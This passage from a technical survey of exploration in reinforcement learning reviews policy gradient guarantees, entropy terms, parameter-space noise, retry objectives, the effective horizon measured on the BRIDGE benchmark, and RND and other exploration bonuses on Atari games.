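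Instead of storing the policy as a network, these algorithms define it by the sum of all past value estimates and recompute the probabilities at every step, which is slow and unlike common practice. Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, train an explicit softmax policy by regression on the logits that the natural gradient would produce. An actor-critic method learns a policy, the actor, and a value estimate, the critic. With 100 features for the policy, 100 for the environment and an error of 0.1, choosing actions takes about 10,000 times less computation than in the method of Liu and colleagues, ignoring constant factors. Lin and colleagues also replace the explicit bonus with Gaussian noise, which they add to each gradient step of the critic. The random spread in the critic's estimates grows where data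 are scarce, which makes the estimates optimistic in much the same way as a bonus.

| Algorithm | What it keeps | Samples for error ε | Extra samples for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-PG | Old policies | 1/ε¹¹ | × 10¹¹ |
| COPOE | Old policies and reused data | 1/ε³ | × 1,000 |
| Optimistic natural policy gradient | Recent batches | 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁴ | × 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Lin and colleagues, on-policy data | Latest batch | 1/ε⁴ | × 10,000 |
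| Lin and colleagues, all data | All data | 1/ε² | × 100 |

The two versions of the last method differ only in whether the critic discards old data. No algorithm can improve on 1/ε² in general, because estimating a single average reward to within ε already takes that many samples. Lin and colleagues' results require policy features rich enough to approximate the critic's estimates, but no assumption about coverage.

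### General value functions and what is missing for neural networks

Tan and colleagues reached 1/ε² for much more general value functions. Their algorithm, NORA, starts from a class of candidate functions, such as all the functions a network can represent. It keeps every candidate whose squared prediction error on all past data is close to the smallest. It then assigns each action the highest value any remaining candidate gives it, so disagreement among the candidates takes the place of the bonus.

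A direct version of this idea, with a critic that estimates the current policy's values, fails because the policy is an exponential of the sum of all past critics, and representing that sum may take an ever larger network. The set of functions the critic must be able to learn then grows with every update, and the regret bound becomes meaningless. NORA's critic instead estimates the values of the best policy, which do not change as the agent learns. NORA also recomputes the critic only when it fits the data badly, which happens on the order of dH log T times in T episodes, and resets the policy to uniform each time. In the twenty-choice task, with *d* = 2, that would be about 550 resets in a million episodes if the hidden constant were 1.

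Here *d* is the *Bellman eluder dimension*, a measure of how often new data can differ from what the agent predicted. It builds on the eluder dimension, which *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) defines as the length of the longest sequence of states and actions, each independent of those before it. An element is independent if two candidate functions can nearly agree on all the earlier elements and still differ clearly on it. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bellman version equals the number of state-action pairs in a tabular environment. In a linear environment, it is about the number of features.

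The eluder dimension of neural networks can be enormous, even for a single neuron. Take input vectors of length 1 that are all at least 60 degrees apart. The neuron max(0, w·x − 1/2), with *w* set equal to one of these vectors, outputs 1/2 at that vector and 0 at all the others. Observing 0 at any number of them therefore does not rule out 1/2 at the next. With 100 input numbers there are more than a million such vectors, and with 1,000 there are more than 10⁶². A guarantee proportional to the eluder dimension is then no better than trying everything. Trained networks may well behave more smoothly, but existing proofs do not show this.

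NORA is also hard to compute. At every state and action, the agent must solve a hard optimisation problem to find the highest value that any well-fitting network gives to that action. Tan and colleagues call the algorithm "generally computationally inefficient". The proof also assumes that the class of networks contains the optimal values, that a companion class contains the result of one exact backward step from any candidate, and that the fitting procedure finds the true minimum. Training a network by gradient descent guarantees none of these conditions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* claims efficient computation, but for deterministic environments in which every policy's values are linear in known features.

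For practical use, Tan and colleagues suggest replacing exact optimism with count-based bonuses, randomised value functions or bonuses from a linear model, and recomputing the critic only when its error is large. Lin and colleagues ran their noisy critic on Atari games with neural networks. Neither proof covers the version with a neural network, because nobody has shown that the substitute used there stays above the true estimation error.

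An agent that already has suitable data can learn without optimism. Tan and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε² for a version with no bonus, provided that it starts with on the order of c·dH⁴/ε² stored samples. The factor *c* measures how poorly those samples cover the states and actions of the optimal policy, much like the distribution mismatch coefficient. In the twenty-choice task, *c* would be 1 for expert demonstrations and about a million for data from an agent that chose at even odds.

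## Small controlled experiments: entropy terms, injected noise and bonuses

The guarantees do not cover the neural networks and heuristic terms that practitioners use, so researchers often study these on problems small enough that the cause of a failure is clear. They usually choose a problem because the failure occurs there, so the share of failed runs does not indicate how common the failure is elsewhere.

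### What an entropy term does to the objective

The most common way to encourage exploration in policy gradient methods is entropy regularisation. The *entropy* of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely (0.69 for two actions). The algorithm multiplies the entropy by a weight τ and adds it to the reward at every step.

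In the corridor with the 0.1 reward, going on in room 1 is worth 0.0103 less than leaving for the cautious policy. The entropy term adds 2.52τ to the value of going on relative to leaving, mostly because it favours whichever action is rare. Any entropy weight τ above about 0.004 therefore reverses the gradient, so that gradient ascent makes going on more likely. The policy that always leaves stops being a local optimum at any positive weight, because the term that favours rare actions, −log π, grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero.

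Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested the effect of an entropy term on a 5 × 5 grid with exact gradients. The agent starts in the top left corner, and two other corners hold a smaller and a larger reward. Without an entropy term, about 25% of random initial policies ended at the smaller reward. With an entropy term whose weight was reduced during training, none ended there.

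They then mapped the objective around the inferior solution. They took a short step from one parameter setting in a random direction and an equal step in the opposite direction, recorded how much each changed the objective, and repeated this for many directions. The difference between the two changes measures the slope in that direction, and their sum measures the curvature. If both steps lower the objective in every direction, the point is a local maximum.

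Around the inferior solution, the slope was negligible and the curvature slightly negative, and a valley of poor policies lay on the straight line to the best solution. With the entropy term, many directions led uphill, and the objective became smooth along that line. Gradient ascent still may not follow it, because the line's direction is not known in advance.

For a harder test, Ahmed and colleagues used three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. They fixed the standard deviation σ of the policy's Gaussian noise, which determines the policy's entropy, instead of adding an entropy term, and used large batches to limit sampling error. They tested the learned policies without noise, using five random seeds. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with more noise ended with two to eight times the reward of those trained at σ = 0.1. The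 best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times the best one at σ = 0.1, apparently because the curvature fluctuated less during training. On HalfCheetah, the noise level barely affected the final reward or the curvature.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that they would have drawn a different conclusion from Hopper and Walker2d alone. Their mapping method also relies on random directions, which could easily miss the few that matter in a network with millions of parameters. The policies they mapped had hundreds. The robot experiments also leave out one drawback of an entropy term, which is that it competes with the reward throughout training.

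### Removing local optima and getting usable gradient estimates

An exploration term can help by changing the shape of the objective or by improving the gradient estimates. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) defines two criteria for each effect. Here "the training objective" means the expected return plus the exploration term.

| Criterion | Requirement |
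|---|---|
| Coherence | The policy that maximises the training objective has a return within ε of the best possible |
| Pseudoconcavity | The training objective has a single stationary point, which is its maximum |
| Efficiency | A step along the estimated gradient raises the training objective with probability at least δ, for almost all parameters |
| Attraction | A step along the estimated gradient raises the *return* with probability at least δ almost everywhere in some region around the maximum, and this region includes the policy that maximises the exploration term alone |

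Coherence and pseudoconcavity conflict. By an older theorem, only potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged in every environment, and such shaping leaves any local optima in place. A term that removes local optima must therefore change the best policy in some environments.

Bolland and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a car in a landscape that has two valley floors. The car starts at rest on the higher floor and gets more reward the lower it is, so staying put is a local optimum and crossing the peak to the lower floor is the best policy. The policy has two parameters, a steering strength and a noise level, so the objective can be drawn as a contour map. They added either the entropy of the actions or the entropy of the car's position, at three weights each. The local optimum remained with small weights and disappeared with large ones, but the large weights also moved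 the maximum to a policy with a clearly lower return. A weight of 0.1 on the position entropy removed the local optimum without this loss of return.

Their second example isolates the problem of estimating the gradient. An agent starts at one end of a row of 15 tiles and earns 100 for reaching the other end. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves in the direction it chose. The policy's only parameter is the probability θ of choosing right, and the return has no suboptimal local optimum. But at θ = 0.5, an agent reaches the target within 100 steps in only about 1.7% of attempts. Bolland and colleagues used batches of eight attempts, so about 87% of batches contain no reward and give a gradient estimate of zero. For smaller θ, success is even rarer. Every objective had its maximum at θ = 1, but adding either entropy term made an update toward that maximum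 more likely. This benefit differs from the smoothing that Ahmed and colleagues measured, and learning curves alone cannot distinguish the two.

### Why random actions are not the same as new states

An entropy term over actions rewards an agent for choosing randomly, not for reaching unfamiliar states. Suppose that in the task of twenty binary choices, a wrong choice leads to a dead end where the agent keeps choosing between two useless options until step 20. The policy with the highest total entropy then picks each option with equal probability at every step and finds the reward about once in a million episodes. If a wrong choice ends the episode instead, only 21 different episodes are possible. The policy with the highest total entropy produces each of them equally often, so it finds the reward once in 21 episodes. Whether action entropy leads to the reward therefore depends on what happens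 after a mistake, which is unrelated to how much the agent knows.

The alternative is to reward the entropy of the state visitation distribution d, with a bonus of −log d(s) that is large in rarely visited states. Bolland and colleagues compared plain return, action entropy and state entropy on simple grid-world mazes from MiniGrid, training a neural network with REINFORCE in five runs per setting. When the only reward was at the target, all three objectives led to good policies in most mazes. In two mazes, including a 16 × 16 empty room, only state entropy led to good policies. With state entropy in those two mazes, the probability that a step improved the return was small at first and rose after some iterations, as the attraction criterion describes.

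Another version of the experiment gave a penalty of 1 for every move. In several mazes the plain method learned to stand still. Both entropy terms got it out of that local optimum, but action entropy tended to leave the policy choosing at random. In two easier mazes the plain method did best, because both terms pulled the final policy away from the optimum.

State entropy is harder to use because the algorithm must estimate how often the policy visits each state. Here a mixture of ten Gaussians over the agent's position was enough, but estimating visit frequencies for camera images would be much harder. Bolland and colleagues also kept each term's weight the same in every maze, so action entropy with a better-tuned weight might have solved more of them.

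### A chain of tempting exits

An entropy term can fail when a small reward is available early, even without sampling error. In *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) used a chain in which the agent can exit from any state for a small reward or continue for none. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 1. They set the exit reward so that exiting immediately gives a fraction β of the best return. The corridor is a chain of this kind, with four decisions and β of about 0.14.

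Their standard test had ten states, nine of which were decision states, and β = 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy that goes on or exits with equal probability, going on is better than exiting in the last five decision states and worse in the first four. That policy makes 94% of its visits to the first four, so the policy gradient mostly pushes it towards exiting.

With exact values, the on-policy update did not converge to the best policy, with or without an entropy term. On the 15-state chain, it failed even with β = 0.1. An entropy term keeps the probability of moving forward above some floor in each state, but the resulting lower bound on the probability of reaching the end is the product of these floors, which shrinks as the chain gets longer.

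Laroche and Tachet des Combes then changed only how the update weights states, replacing the visitation distribution d(s) with an even mixture of d(s) and a uniform distribution over all states. The new update is no longer the gradient of the return, but it quickly solved 25-state chains with β = 0.95. The improvement spreads back from the last state, as it does when episodes start in many places.

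They also proved that, with exact values, such updates converge to the optimal policy in every environment if and only if the update weights of each state, summed over training, grow without limit. If an advantageous action remained in some state, each update there would raise the value by an amount proportional to its weight, and an infinite sum of weights would push the value past its upper bound, which is impossible. The condition doesn't limit how long convergence takes. In the rough estimate for the corridor, visits to room 4 grew like log log log *t*, which satisfies the condition but is too slow to be useful in practice. Laroche and Tachet des Combes saw similar delays on hard chains and recommend giving every state a constant share of the updates.

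An agent that learns from experience needs data from a state before it can update there. One algorithm therefore trains two policies, each of which controls whole episodes. The first only exploits, and the second only explores, with a bonus for rarely tried actions. The exploiting policy learns from the stored data of both. In more than 200 runs per method on a ten-state chain, every version of this algorithm found the best policy. On-policy updates failed with and without an entropy term, and succeeded only with a strong count-based bonus in their value estimates.

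As a control, the same paper includes environments with randomly generated transitions, where any policy has some chance of reaching every state. All the methods solved these except those with a strong bonus, which were still exploring when the experiment ended. The exceptions included the one on-policy setting that had solved the chain. The random environments are no more typical of real tasks than the chain is, but the results show that a strong bonus that helps in one environment can hurt in another.

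A test with neural networks used a 15 × 15 grid divided into four rooms. Over ten seeds, the two-policy algorithm reached the maximum score, while two standard methods that learn from stored data did not, even with the same RND bonus added to their rewards. On the harder version, where no episode starts in the goal's room, some runs of the two-policy algorithm plateaued for a while before succeeding. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call the test a proof of concept, and it did not include PPO.

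### Bonuses on a flat chain and on two locks

The chain that gives policy gradients an exponentially small gradient has only a distant reward, with no exit that offers a smaller one sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that entropy terms and their own MADE term speed up exact gradient ascent on this chain. They used H = 8, so plain gradient ascent is already slow with only eight decision states, far below the H = 562 at which the theoretical bound on the gradient begins to apply. At H = 8, a policy that chooses each action with equal probability has a value of about 0.0007, while the best policy has a value of 3.1. The weight of every extra term shrank as one over the square root of the number of steps, so the terms affected the early updates most and distorted the final policy little.

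In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested learning from sampled data on a pair of *combination locks*. The agent's first action selects one of two chains. In each chain, one action always leads to a dead end, and the other sometimes does. One lock ends in a reward of 1 and the other in 0.1, and each correct step carries a small penalty, so heading for a dead end is a local optimum. They combined three bonuses with three algorithms. With all three algorithms, MADE did better than the standard bonus of 1/√n and about as well as a bonus that also uses the variance of the next state's value. One of the algorithms was a form of PPO, but it computed its values from a model built on all past data, so the experiment does not show how any of these bonuses would work for an on-policy learner that discards its old batches.

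Agarwal and colleagues ran that missing test on a harsher version of the locks. Each state has ten actions, nine of which lead to a dead end. Every correct step gives a reward of −1/H, where H is the length of the lock. The final reward is 5 in one lock and 2 in the other. They compared PPO, PPO with an RND bonus, and the PPO version of their PC-PG. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, that found the best policy.

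| Length of each lock | Chance of opening a lock with random actions | PPO | PPO with RND | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0 | 11 | 20 |

Plain PPO learned to head for a dead end and avoid the step costs. The RND bonus was large enough to outweigh those costs, and the agent explored to the end of one lock. But its policy then quickly became nearly deterministic, and it did not go back to explore the other lock. Across the three longer locks, 29 of 60 runs found the larger reward, about as many as if the agent had opened one lock at random and stayed there. On the shortest lock, where PPO always succeeded without the bonus, adding it led to five failures.

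A record of visits shows the agent abandoning the second lock, which supports the explanation that an agent loses the route to unexplored places as its bonus shrinks. But Agarwal and colleagues built the task so that an agent must return to its first decision after a success. They also gave all three methods a clean encoding of the lock, the position and the time step. With camera images, PC-PG would need good features before it could tell which states its stored policies had covered.

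Two further tests, with five seeds each, gave similar results. In mazes without any reward, PC-PG visited a much larger share of the locations over 10 million steps than PPO with RND, while plain PPO's coverage hardly grew. In MountainCar, the agent gets a reward of 100 for pushing a car up a hill and a small penalty for every push. PPO learned to do nothing, PPO with RND solved the task on some seeds, and PC-PG found a good policy on all of them.

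### Noise in the weights instead of the actions

Storing old policies takes memory and training time. Making ordinary noise consistent within an episode takes less of both. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the policy network at the start of each episode and keeps the altered network until the episode ends. If the agent returns to a state, it makes the same choice, whereas action noise would give a new one. The method raises the noise when the altered and original networks choose actions that are too similar, and lowers it when the actions differ too much.

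One experiment tested parameter noise on a chain where the agent starts next to a reward of 0.001 and a reward of 1 is at the far end. The learner was DQN, a value-based method that uses a neural network, trained with three random seeds at each chain length. DQN failed on chains of moderate length with epsilon-greedy noise but succeeded with parameter noise. It also needed fewer episodes than bootstrapped DQN, a more computationally demanding method that trains several value estimates and follows one at a time.

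Plappert and colleagues warn that this chain is extremely simple, because the best strategy is always to go right. How much the noise helps depends on how the network shares its parameters. Suppose the same option is correct at every step of the twenty-choice task, and a deterministic policy makes every choice by the sign of one shared weight. If that weight is near zero, noise on it gives the whole correct sequence in half of all episodes. With a separate weight for each choice, the noise must independently give all twenty weights the right sign, and the chance is again one in a million. Real networks lie between these extremes, so parameter noise searches well only among behaviours that a network can reach by changing shared parameters. Unlike the noise in randomised value functions, it also does not shrink where the agent has more data.

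HalfCheetah gives a more informative comparison, because noisier actions had not improved the final policies there in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues. Plappert and colleagues trained it with DDPG, a method that learns action values and adjusts a deterministic policy to maximise them. Without noise, or with either of two kinds of action noise, the robot flipped onto its back and wriggled forward, and it never learned anything better. With parameter noise, it did the same at first and then found a faster way to move. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive, but in both, extra randomness in the actions did not improve the final policy. On most of the other robot tasks, DDPG learned good policies without any noise, which Plappert and colleagues attribute to rewards that already guide the agent step by step. When they added parameter noise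 to TRPO, results on Walker2d varied less between seeds.

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, used gradient descent to learn the size of the noise along with the weights. This learned noise replaced epsilon-greedy noise in two value-based agents and the entropy reward in an actor-critic agent, and scores rose substantially on a wide range of Atari games. Since the reward gradient sets the noise, it may also shrink the noise too early, as it does in Williams's Gaussian case. *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018) argues that equal noise in every direction can be inefficient in a large network, and adapts the shape of the noise instead. The hardest tasks still need directed exploration. Plappert and colleagues report that parameter noise did not produce enough exploration in Montezuma's Revenge.

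### Counting only the best of several tries

The ordinary objective itself shrinks a policy's noise, since bad samples lower the average. *Retry objectives* count only the best of M samples, so a bad sample costs nothing if another one is good. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, studied the version

$$J^M(\pi,s)=\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_M\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[\max_{m}Q(s,a_m)\right]$$

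With M = 1, this is the usual average. A policy that always takes the best action maximises it for any M, but adding an entropy term moves the maximum to a policy that stays random.

Their illustration is a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a reward of −a² for action *a*. The ordinary expected reward is −μ² − σ², so its gradient always lowers σ, even when the mean is far from the best action, 0. An entropy term with a weight of 0.1 moves the best σ from 0 to 0.22. For M of 2 or more, Nishimori and Parmas proved that the gradient raises σ whenever σ is small enough and the reward has a nonzero slope at the mean. As σ approaches zero, the rate is

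$$\frac{\partial J^M}{\partial\sigma}\;\to\;|\text{slope of the reward at }\mu|\cdot\beta_M$$

where β_M is the average of the largest of M draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.42 for eight. At μ = 1 the slope has size 2, so the rate is 1.13 for M = 2 and 2.85 for M = 8. Near the best action the gradient becomes weaker as M grows, so the noise also disappears more slowly. The common optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, partly cancels this second effect.

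The theorem does not help at a local optimum, because the slope there is zero. If a policy has settled on a lower hill with little noise left, a small increase in σ lowers its objective, just as it would at the true optimum. Retry objectives can therefore keep the search from narrowing too early on a slope, but they do not move a policy away from a local optimum it has reached.

Nishimori and Parmas built the objective into an actor-critic algorithm and tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds and 3 million steps each. With M above 1, returns were comparable to those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method with an entropy bonus, and generally above PPO's. Action entropy was higher with M above 1 than with M = 1 on six of the seven tasks. But their estimates of how widely the agents spread over states showed no consistent gain over SAC, and the two methods performed about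 equally on a sparse-reward version of a reaching task. The algorithm draws several actions in a stored state and takes the highest of their estimated values, without retrying anything in the environment, so it can only choose among outcomes that the value network already predicts.

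## Benchmark studies: where random exploration works and where bonuses help

Researchers can use benchmarks, the collections of games and simulated robots on which many groups compare their methods, to measure how often random exploration fails outside the chain and lock problems designed to defeat it. In most benchmark environments for which researchers have computed exact solutions, random play is enough to reveal the best actions. The exceptions include some of the best-known games in the field.

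### 155 environments with exact answers

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built the BRIDGE dataset from 67 Atari video games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. For each one, a program visited every state and recorded the reward and next state for every action. The best policy, and the value of any other policy, can be calculated exactly from these tables. All 155 environments are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, partly because longer ones would have made some of the tables too large.

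Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the action values of the policy that picks every action with equal probability. An agent that always takes the action with the highest of these values is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, even though the values assume random play from the next step on. The researchers also trained PPO in each environment for five million steps and checked whether it found an optimal policy.

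| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's values? | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of those without it. A likely reason is that PPO starts close to the random policy, so its first updates follow these values. If the values rank the actions correctly, those updates move the policy toward better actions in every state the agent visits.

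An environment can have the property and still require a lot of data, which may explain many of the 24 failures in the first row. The task of twenty binary choices has the property, since the correct option has a higher value under random play at every choice. But at the first choice the difference is only 2⁻¹⁹, so an agent needs a huge number of random episodes to detect it. In the 15 environments that lack the property but where PPO succeeded, planning a few steps ahead was enough to correct the random policy's values.

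### The effective horizon

To combine planning depth and data in one number, Laidlaw and colleagues devised a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It fixes the agent's actions one at a time, from the first step to the last. To choose the next action, GORP replays the actions it has already fixed, tries every possible sequence of *k* further actions, and finishes each episode with random actions. It runs each sequence *m* times, averages the returns, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and T steps per episode, the total number of steps is

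$$T^2A^k m=T^2A^{H},\qquad H=k+\log_A m$$

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H, over all choices of *k*, at which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1/2. It is unrelated to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of earlier sections. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of TA^T steps, so an environment with a small H is far easier than the worst case of the same length.

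In the twenty-choice task, if only a perfect run earns a reward, GORP does best by trying every sequence of 19 choices once and making the last one at random, which gives an effective horizon of about 19. If each correct choice earns 1 and an error still ends the episode, one attempt per option identifies the correct one, because it always earns at least 1 more than an incorrect one. So *k* and *m* are both 1, the effective horizon is 1, and GORP needs only 40 episodes. The result is the same if the agent receives the total at the end of the episode, because GORP uses only returns.

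Planning further ahead changes the agent's choice in longer versions of the corridor with the 0.1 reward. With four rooms, continuing from room 1 is worth 0.166 under random play, more than the 0.1 for leaving. With six rooms, continuing is worth only 0.099, so an agent that acts greedily on these values leaves immediately. Setting *k* to 2 lets the agent also continue from room 2 before acting randomly, which raises the value to 0.108, so the agent continues. With seven rooms, *k* must be 4 for the agent to continue.

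The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The formula gives an estimate of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the effective-horizon estimate is over a hundred times too high.

Across the whole dataset, the formula predicts PPO's results much better than older theoretical bounds do. The table compares them on the environments PPO solved, except in the last column, which covers all 155.

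| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO's learning time | Median error, as a factor | Correct about whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6 million | 72% |
| Bound for optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| Learning time of DQN | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Always guessing that PPO succeeds would be correct 61% of the time. The 86% is somewhat inflated, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off between success and failure that worked best on the same data. They also found that the bounds built on the myopic exploration gap, which measures how easily random noise can find a better policy, were often too large to be informative.

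The measure is less useful for predicting the effect of a change to one environment. Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the mazes in 77 ways and compared the predicted change in PPO's learning time with the real one. The correlation was 0.48, and the median error was a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 1.3 for a forecast of no change.

The short episodes are a bigger limitation. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of actions apart even for a perfect player, so a version with at most 200 steps leaves out much of what makes the game hard. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ran GORP on deterministic, full-length versions of seven Atari games. It beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of them on three more, which suggests that random play is informative in long games too. But nobody can calculate the effective horizon of these games, because they have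 too many states to list in a table. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability of a neural network to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

This result largely holds when the environments are not deterministic. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 environments random by repeating the previous action with 25% probability at each step. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best return. Many of the others needed only one to four more steps of planning.

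GORP cannot work here, because replaying the same actions no longer leads to the same state. Its replacement, SQIRL, still explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the return from each state and action instead of relying on repeated attempts from one state. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. Since SQIRL explores only at random, the environments it solves don't require exploration bonuses.

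### Several bonuses on one agent

Bonuses should help in games where random exploration fails. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), the pseudo-count agent reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million frames, while the same agent without a bonus reached two. That result made the game the standard test of exploration. For a long time, though, it was hard to tell whether bonuses helped where random exploration failed, because research groups tested them with different learning algorithms, amounts of training and versions of the games.

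*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared several bonuses using the same agent, Rainbow, on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Rainbow is a value-based method that combines several improvements to DQN. The bonuses were RND, pseudo-counts from two density models, and ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the results of the agent's own actions. The comparison also included epsilon-greedy exploration and the noisy networks of Fortunato and colleagues.

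On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses helped a great deal. RND and both kinds of older pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, while epsilon-greedy did poorly and ICM did only slightly better. On the six other sparse-reward games that researchers class as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy clearly beat them. Researchers had classed these games as hard because an early DQN agent failed on them, but a stronger agent did as well without a bonus as with one.

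Exploration bonuses raised scores in some of the 60 games and lowered them in others, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. After 50 million frames, pseudo-counts from one density model scored 19,228 on Seaquest, compared with 4,916 for epsilon-greedy, but the same bonus scored 5 on Robotank, compared with 62 for epsilon-greedy. Only noisy networks clearly improved on epsilon-greedy over the whole set, although they did worse than most bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

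Ali Taïga and colleagues had followed the common practice of tuning the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two of them on five easier games. The bonuses still helped little outside a few games. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and some scores fell.

These results suggest that Rainbow's memory may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. Rainbow stores past experience and replays surprising transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare success many times. PPO discards each batch after a few updates. A bonus that makes the agent repeat a rare event should therefore help PPO more, but this has to be tested with PPO itself.

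### The same bonus with PPO

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They trained PPO with RND for 1.97 billion frames per run, about ten times as many as in the Rainbow comparison. The table gives the final average scores on six hard games.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
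| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND helped greatly on three games and hardly at all on the other three. Plain PPO scored 2,497 points on Montezuma's Revenge, but reaching that score takes little exploration when each run lasts about 490 million steps. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random finds the first key every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room every few million.

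Besides adding the bonus, Burda and colleagues trained separate value estimates for the game's rewards and for the bonus, and let the bonus continue to count after a "game over". Otherwise an agent would avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room, because dying would end its bonuses. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, a shorter workshop version of the Rainbow comparison, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) note that they tested the RND bonus without these additions.

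The choice of baseline can change the conclusion as much as the bonus does. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combined PPO with a different bonus and also trained for about two billion frames in the same randomised version of the games. With this bonus, PPO scored 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge, while plain PPO scored 29, far below the 2,497 for plain PPO in the table. On Venture, plain PPO scored 1,875, about as much as PPO with RND in the runs of Burda and colleagues, whose plain PPO scored 0. The two papers measure scores slightly differently (one reports the best average during training, the other the final average), but that can hardly explain gaps this large. RND's apparent success on Venture may be largely due to a weak baseline.

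Burda and colleagues found a large discrepancy between two sets of runs with the same settings, and suspect that luck in early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, decides much of the score on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents scored higher with more data from parallel copies of the game. Those with 32 copies averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames, and those with 1,024 copies averaged 10,070 after about 16 billion.

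Some problems remained at larger scale. To finish the first level, the player needs to save two keys for the last two doors instead of spending them on nearer doors that give an immediate reward. The agent rarely did this, and Burda and colleagues conclude that coordinated decisions over long periods are beyond their method. After collecting all the rewards it could get reliably, the agent often kept jumping over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that the bonus stayed high there because such dangerous moments are rare in the agent's experience.

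A bonus that rewards errors in predicting the next observation did much worse, scoring 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. That agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary.

Smaller studies also find that the value of a bonus depends on the task and on what the agent observes. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four bonuses on MiniGrid mazes. Agents with bonuses based on state counts explored best when they received a compact description of their surroundings, and much worse when they received colour images. A bonus may slow learning in a game or robot task with frequent rewards. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) reports that ICM, RND and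 a third bonus could all do so in such an environment.

### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, proposed two reasons why agents with exploration bonuses stall even on games where the bonuses help. One is *detachment*, in which the agent loses the route to unexplored places, as in the earlier example of two corridors. A large enough store of past experience could in theory prevent this, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it would have to be so large that training would become unstable.

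The other cause, *derailment*, applies even to an agent that still knows the way. A bonus can attract the agent to a promising place, but the agent discovers new places only by varying its actions, and it usually varies them throughout the episode. On a long route, noise small enough to let the agent return is too small to let it explore much after arriving. Suppose the route to a distant room takes 300 correct actions, any mistake ruins the attempt, and each action has a 0.05 probability of being replaced by a random mistake. The agent then arrives about once in five million attempts. If the probability is 0.005, it arrives in 22% of attempts, but then tries something new only about once every 200 steps.

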